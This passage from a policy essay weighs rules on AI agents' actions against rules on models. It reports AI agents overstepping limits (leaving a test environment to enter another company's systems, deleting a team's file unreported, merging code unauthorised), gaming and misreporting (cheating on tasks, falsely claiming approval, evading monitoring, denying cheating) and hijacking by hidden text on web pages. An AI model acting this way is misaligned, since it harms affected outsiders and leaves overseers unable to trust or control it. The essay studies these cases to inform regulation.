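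A fine has no effect on Lucy, and no court can make it pay compensation. A law against releasing such an agent would deter only people who expect to be caught. Credentials do not help if the agent never had any or is no longer under its principal's control.

The more common problem will probably be an agent whose owner nobody can find. Hugging Face didn't know who the owner was for five days, and it found out because OpenAI came forward. A criminal, or a company with less to lose if it was discovered later, might have stayed silent.

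Authorities could still act against the services that such an agent needs. Lucy's server belongs to a hosting company, which can switch it off without knowing who started the agent. A host that ignores a credible warning could become liable for damage the agent does afterward, much as the alerts OpenAI received make its case look worse. This would limit further harm but would not compensate people for losses before the warning.

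Compensation would need a separate source of money. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. If the law required insurance for high-risk agents, it could add a similar levy on premiums to compensate the victims of agents that nobody can trace. Careful companies would then pay for damage that others caused, as careful drivers do, so the fund should cover only serious losses and exclude minor ones such as a supplier's missing discount.

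## Testing whether rules on actions work without rules on models

Most of the action rules discussed so far put duties on deployers, banks, suppliers and hosts. The developer appears mainly as someone the deployer may sue afterwards. If such rules are enough by themselves, a legislature can control agents and still leave people free to build models. Five cases make a fair test, because they differ in who is at fault:

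- The furniture firm lawfully runs its purchasing agent without any limits of its own, and the agent tries to pay $200,000 by mistake.
- A dishonest seller hides text on a product page, and the text makes the agent order 500 tins of varnish.
- A criminal downloads an open-weight model, gives it no credential and uses it to steal card details from online shops.
- A developer tests an unreleased model, and the agents leave the test environment and enter another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.
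- The firm buys a reputable agent and sets sensible limits, but the agent opens false accounts because the manager asked for the best price.

| Case | Action rule | Who enforces it | What a model rule would add | Would the model rule reach the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless deployer | Spending cap for the whole firm | The bank | Agents that ask before unusual payments | Partly, since the firm can switch the question off |
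| Hijacked agent | Spending cap, approved sellers, runtime check | The bank and the firm | Training to ignore instructions on web pages | Yes, though some attacks would still work |
| Criminal with an open-weight model | Ban on unauthorised entry; refusal of agents without credentials | Hosts, payment companies, the shops and the police | Tests before release | Not once the files are public |
| Unreleased models in testing | Ban on unauthorised entry; duty to report it | A regulator or court, afterwards | Isolation, monitoring and tests of internal models | Only if the rule applies before release |
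| Well-configured agent | One account per customer; runtime check | The supplier and the firm | Training that makes rule-breaking rarer | Yes, without eliminating it |

Rules on actions work best against carelessness. A bank that caps the firm's total spending stops the $200,000 payment without knowing which model produced it. The bank also knows better than the developer what counts as an unusual payment for a furniture workshop, so a rule on the model would add little.

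Hijacking is harder to prevent with rules on actions. A cap limits the loss, but an order for $1,900 of unwanted varnish from an approved seller would pass every check the firm is likely to have. How often hidden text works depends heavily on the model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in tests by the security company Gray Swan. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, attackers had a 94.3 per cent success rate over 15 attempts. The firm can choose a resistant model, but it depends on developers to build one.

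### What chokepoints can do

One argument that action rules are enough is that, to do harm outside its own computer, an agent usually needs a server, an account or a way to move money. Companies supply these things, and there are far fewer hosts and payment networks than agents. A duty on a host or payment network applies whatever model the agent runs on and whether or not anyone has registered it. The criminal's agent can attack a shop without a credential, but if it runs on a rented server, the host can switch it off. The criminal also has to turn the stolen card details into money, and a payment company can freeze the proceeds.

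Rules on models offer little help once a criminal has a copy of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied, or switch off a copy on someone else's machine, and the criminal can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to regulate large developers, admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt these controls would work without close cooperation between countries. They recommend heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which is closer to strengthening chokepoints than to regulating models.

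Developers can also promise only so much. OpenAI said in September that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. If the leading developers cannot yet do this reliably, a law requiring every model to obey every rule would effectively ban agents, whereas a bank can already enforce a spending cap.

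Liability might also improve models without placing any duty on developers. A firm that has to pay when its agent opens fake accounts will prefer a model that rarely does so, and developers will compete to supply one.

The chokepoint argument is good, but it works better against one agent than against many. Suppose a criminal's agent has to get past a host, a payment company and a shop's login checks, and each independently stops 60 per cent of attempts. Only 6.4 per cent of attempts get past all three. But if the criminal sends 20 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73 per cent. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, each service would have to stop about 83 per cent of attempts. Real services might stop more attempts by sharing warnings, or fewer because one trick could fool them all.

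People can also do some kinds of harm without going through a chokepoint that would refuse them. A criminal with a powerful enough computer at home doesn't need a host, and someone who only wants to destroy a shop's records has no proceeds to freeze. Hosts could watch their customers more closely, but that would reduce the privacy of everyone else who rents a server.

### Unreleased models inside a company

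Chokepoints are weakest when a developer is testing its own agents. OpenAI chose the models, the task and the safeguards for its July test, and the agents didn't need to buy anything, so the victim was the first outsider in a position to stop them.

Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues that current policy has a large gap because rules tied to a model's release don't cover the months before it, when a company's own staff use its most capable system. Toner (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the White House had begun in practice to require safety tests before a company releases a leading model, but one of the two models behind the break-in was still awaiting clearance for release.

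Toner compares AI companies to trading firms, chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. The state supervises what happens inside these places because the work can hurt outsiders, whether or not the organization ever sells a product. Toner would start by running the existing pre-release tests on the best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Later measures could include containment standards, compulsory incident reports and resident examiners like the officials who work inside large banks.

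A defender of action rules could argue, with some justification, that entering a stranger's computer is an action and that strict liability for it would give developers a strong reason to isolate their tests. But a court acts after the break-in, and liability does little to deter a developer with few assets. The law can require isolation beforehand only by telling developers how to run their laboratories.

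Quarterly tests would also leave a gap, since a model finished the day after one test could run untested for three months. A better rule would require a test before a model first gets internet access, powerful tools or permission to work unsupervised. The July break-in began in a safety test, so more testing is useful only if the tests are well isolated. Outside evaluators should also have to isolate their tests. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

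### Why outside checks do not replace training

Kaul and colleagues, who designed a runtime check called AgentBound, write that "Runtime governance cannot substitute for training-time alignment". They argue that a check stops particular actions but doesn't change how the model plans or interprets instructions. AgentBound, which combines the verdicts of several checkers, also can't stop actions that reach an outside system without passing through it. Kaul and colleagues have yet to publish test results, so their argument rests on the framework's design, but it runs against their interest in showing how much a check can do.

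Experiments with instructions support the same conclusion. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, models cheated in 33 per cent of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5 per cent. A careful deployer can therefore reduce cheating a good deal without the developer's help. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning than without one. As models searched the web less, they probed the test's own infrastructure more, as one would expect if the instructions blocked one route to the forbidden result without removing the tendency to pursue it.

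Agents break rules in ordinary work as well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of them, and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. At those rates, a software team that runs 50 sessions a day would have about one serious case of each kind daily. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users have reported, 237 of them involving unauthorised access. These reports are unverified and can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that users of many products encounter it.

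A supplier that counts accounts and a firm that runs a good check can stop most of the harm from the false accounts. Preventing breaches of duties that are hard to code, such as good faith, depends mostly on what the model is inclined to do.

### Gray Swan's measurements of cheating

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that made it clearer how much this inclination varies between models. It includes a benchmark of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it properly. The tracker publishes reward hacking scores for 20 models. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

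The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. No law on computer misuse would clearly cover that deletion, because the agent had permission to access the storage area.

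The table gives five of the scores. The last two columns apply them to 1,000 tasks and to an outside check assumed to stop 95 per cent of the cheating, as in the earlier examples.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating in 1,000 tasks | Left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 2 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 4 |
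| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 25 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 31 |

With the same check, a firm using the worst model would have nearly 80 times as much cheating as a firm using the best. To bring Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 0.4 cases, the check would have to stop 99.94 per cent of them, far more than any check has stopped in tests on realistic policies. The difference in cases is even larger for rules that nobody has coded, because the check stops nothing and the firm faces 628 cases with the worst model, compared with 8 with the best.

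Developers therefore have a large influence over how often agents break rules. Scores also differ between models from the same company, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research from August, which found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A deployer does not see that training and cannot undo it.

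The seven models with the lowest scores achieved them without a legal duty, which weakens this evidence for imposing one. All seven come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a deployer can choose one of them. But deployers can choose well only if somebody publishes comparable results. That supports requiring developers to allow independent tests and disclose the scores, which would be much less burdensome than requiring a licence.

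A legal limit on the score would be premature. Claude Opus 5.5's range of uncertainty is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so a regulator could not tell whether the model met a limit of 5 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them, but this also makes them harder for outsiders to check. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on further benchmarks. Its results also depend on the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

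The four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested did badly, scoring from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the developers of some of the worst. A legal limit strict enough to matter would therefore affect open models most, and smaller companies often build on these because they can run and change them freely.

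### When agents learn to cheat from each other

Scoring each model separately doesn't measure how agents behave when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted.

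Rejecting cheats did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

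This complicates a model rule as much as an action rule. A developer could honestly report a low score for a single agent, and a deployer could then make a group of agents running the same model cheat routinely by letting them read one another's work. The natural duty on the deployer is to remove cheats from shared records, because labelling them as rejected is not enough, but the deployer would have to find them first. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 64.88 out of 100 on Meta's HackBench, which tests how well models find cheating in agents' logs.

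### A duty to build agents that obey the law

The law could cover developers in several ways. In the most ambitious proposal, *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that in high-stakes settings the law should require developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally, even when their principals want them to. They would also impose legal duties directly on agents, much as the law came to recognise companies as legal persons.

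They worry most about government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but an agent built only to be loyal might carry them out. Liability is a weak safeguard there because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. They therefore present the duty as a complement to liability where liability does too little to prevent serious harm.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, and future agents could look up changes in the law or consult a lawyer in a hard case. This ability would be an advantage over runtime checks when the law imposes a broad duty such as good faith.

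In the five cases, a law-following agent would refuse to enter Hugging Face's systems and would probably refuse to invent company names. But following the law would not prevent the mistaken payment of $200,000 or the order for 500 tins of varnish, because it isn't illegal for an agent to waste its principal's money. The criminal would avoid a law-following agent or retrain it.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. The proposal is legally new because it gives duties to an actor that is not a full legal person, and the paper looks to Spanish law for an existing parallel. The technical problem is more serious. If the best developers still measure some cheating in ordinary tasks, they could not meet an absolute duty to build obedient agents. They could more easily meet a duty to test for lawbreaking, publish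 the results and fix known failures. The idea is still at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it only as "plausibly desirable".

The duty's cost to small companies depends on which agents it covers. If it covered all agents, a two-person startup selling a purchasing agent would have to show that the agent obeyed the law everywhere the startup's customers traded. If it covered only agents that governments use, the startup could avoid the cost by staying out of that market.

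### The power to shut a model down

A shutdown rule is based on the assumption that models will sometimes misbehave, so it requires their developers to be able to stop them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, generally covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The bill applies to a company only if it makes such a system available to others, for example as a hosted service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

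The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and suspend risky accounts. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage, and a system's pursuit of a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.

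Fines would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal.

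Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Several AI safety groups support it, while the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American companies less competitive (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In an interview on 6 August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year, citing further hacks by companies' models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

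The bill might not cover the incident that its sponsors cite. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but nothing in the bill states this. A clearer text would exempt only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment. It is also unclear how far the bill covers unreleased models. It applies only to companies that sell access to a system, so a laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt. Once a company does sell access, the shutdown duty could extend to its other expensive systems, including unreleased ones.

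The bill would do nothing about the criminal's downloaded copy. It could also hurt small businesses indirectly. The furniture firm is far below the thresholds, but its agent would stop working if the government shut down the model it runs on. The bill lets regulators consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or returning to an earlier version, which would often be better for firms that depend on the system.

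### European powers over general-purpose models

The European Union can already enforce rules on models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers apply whatever a customer uses the model for, so the Commission can use them without having to classify a purchasing agent by its intended use.

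The Commission's powers over models are most useful for hijacked agents and for well-configured agents that break rules. If one model release made thousands of purchasing agents invent company names, each cheated supplier would see only its own false customers, but the Commission could examine the model itself. It is less certain that these powers cover unreleased models, because the AI Act's research exemption may cover internal tests. Restricting an open-weight model could stop its official distribution in Europe but would not remove existing copies.

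The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with high-impact capabilities, which spares most small developers. But its fines could still hurt them, because the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of one and a half times that amount, while one with €10 billion faces a maximum of 3 per cent. The Commission can impose less, but a small developer's lawyers will consider the maximum when advising it.

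### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, which avoids having to decide which models are dangerous. Their sample legal text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this to include only a handful of American companies. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, and the two proposals could be combined in a law that requires only these companies to build law-abiding agents.

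Rules on companies suit unreleased models better than the other approaches do. Before any release, they can cover how a company trains, stores and uses its models, who has access to them, and how it guards against sabotage by staff. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer quietly uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger depends on the company's other systems and employees as well as the model, so an inspector who looked only at the model would miss much of it.

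It also avoids arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one. Developers often change the models behind agents, so a duty tied to each "new" model would be hard to apply. The company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities or tendencies it had found in its systems, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. The lightest version would only require disclosures, while stricter ones might require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or inspections as intensive as those of nuclear power stations.

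A developer could try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Cheap models are a harder problem, because a company that spends $50 million to build a model almost as capable as last year's best would be exempt, and so would everyone who downloads it.

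### What each approach costs small builders

The costs differ more in who pays them than in how strict they are.

| Approach | Who must comply | Unreleased models | Released open-weight models | Burden on small builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to build law-following agents | Developers of agents in high-stakes settings | Covered if the duty begins before release | No hold over altered copies | Low for government use only, high if it covers every agent |
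| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies above both financial thresholds | Uncertain | Cannot stop downloaded copies | No direct duties; risk of losing a supplier's model |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Providers that offer such models in the EU | Uncertain because of the research exemption | Can restrict distribution only | Lighter duties for most, but a high maximum fine |
| Rules for large AI companies | Companies spending over $1 billion a year | Covered | Covers the developer, not later users | No direct duties |

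If testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost every developer $2 million a year, they would take up 0.2 per cent of a large company's $1 billion research budget but 40 per cent of a startup's $5 million budget. The startup would have to give up products or engineers to comply, which would give the large company an advantage. Perault objected to duties on developers for this reason, and exempting companies below a high spending threshold largely resolves the objection.

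Action rules have fixed costs too. Someone has to issue credentials, code the firm's policies and store its logs, and a furniture workshop is less able to do this than a company with a thousand engineers. If a model cheats often, every firm that deploys it needs stricter checks and more reviewers. Suppose 10,000 firms each spend $500 a year guarding against the same fault. Together they spend $5 million a year, but a developer that could fix the fault for $1 million has little reason to do so if it pays none of the firms' costs.

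The least burdensome useful addition to rules on actions is therefore a short list of duties for the largest developers. They should isolate and monitor their internal agents, report any that enter outside systems, and let independent testers publish comparable results on cheating and hijacking. They would not need permission to train or release a model. A startup that builds a purchasing agent on a large developer's model would have no new duties and could read the test results before choosing a model.
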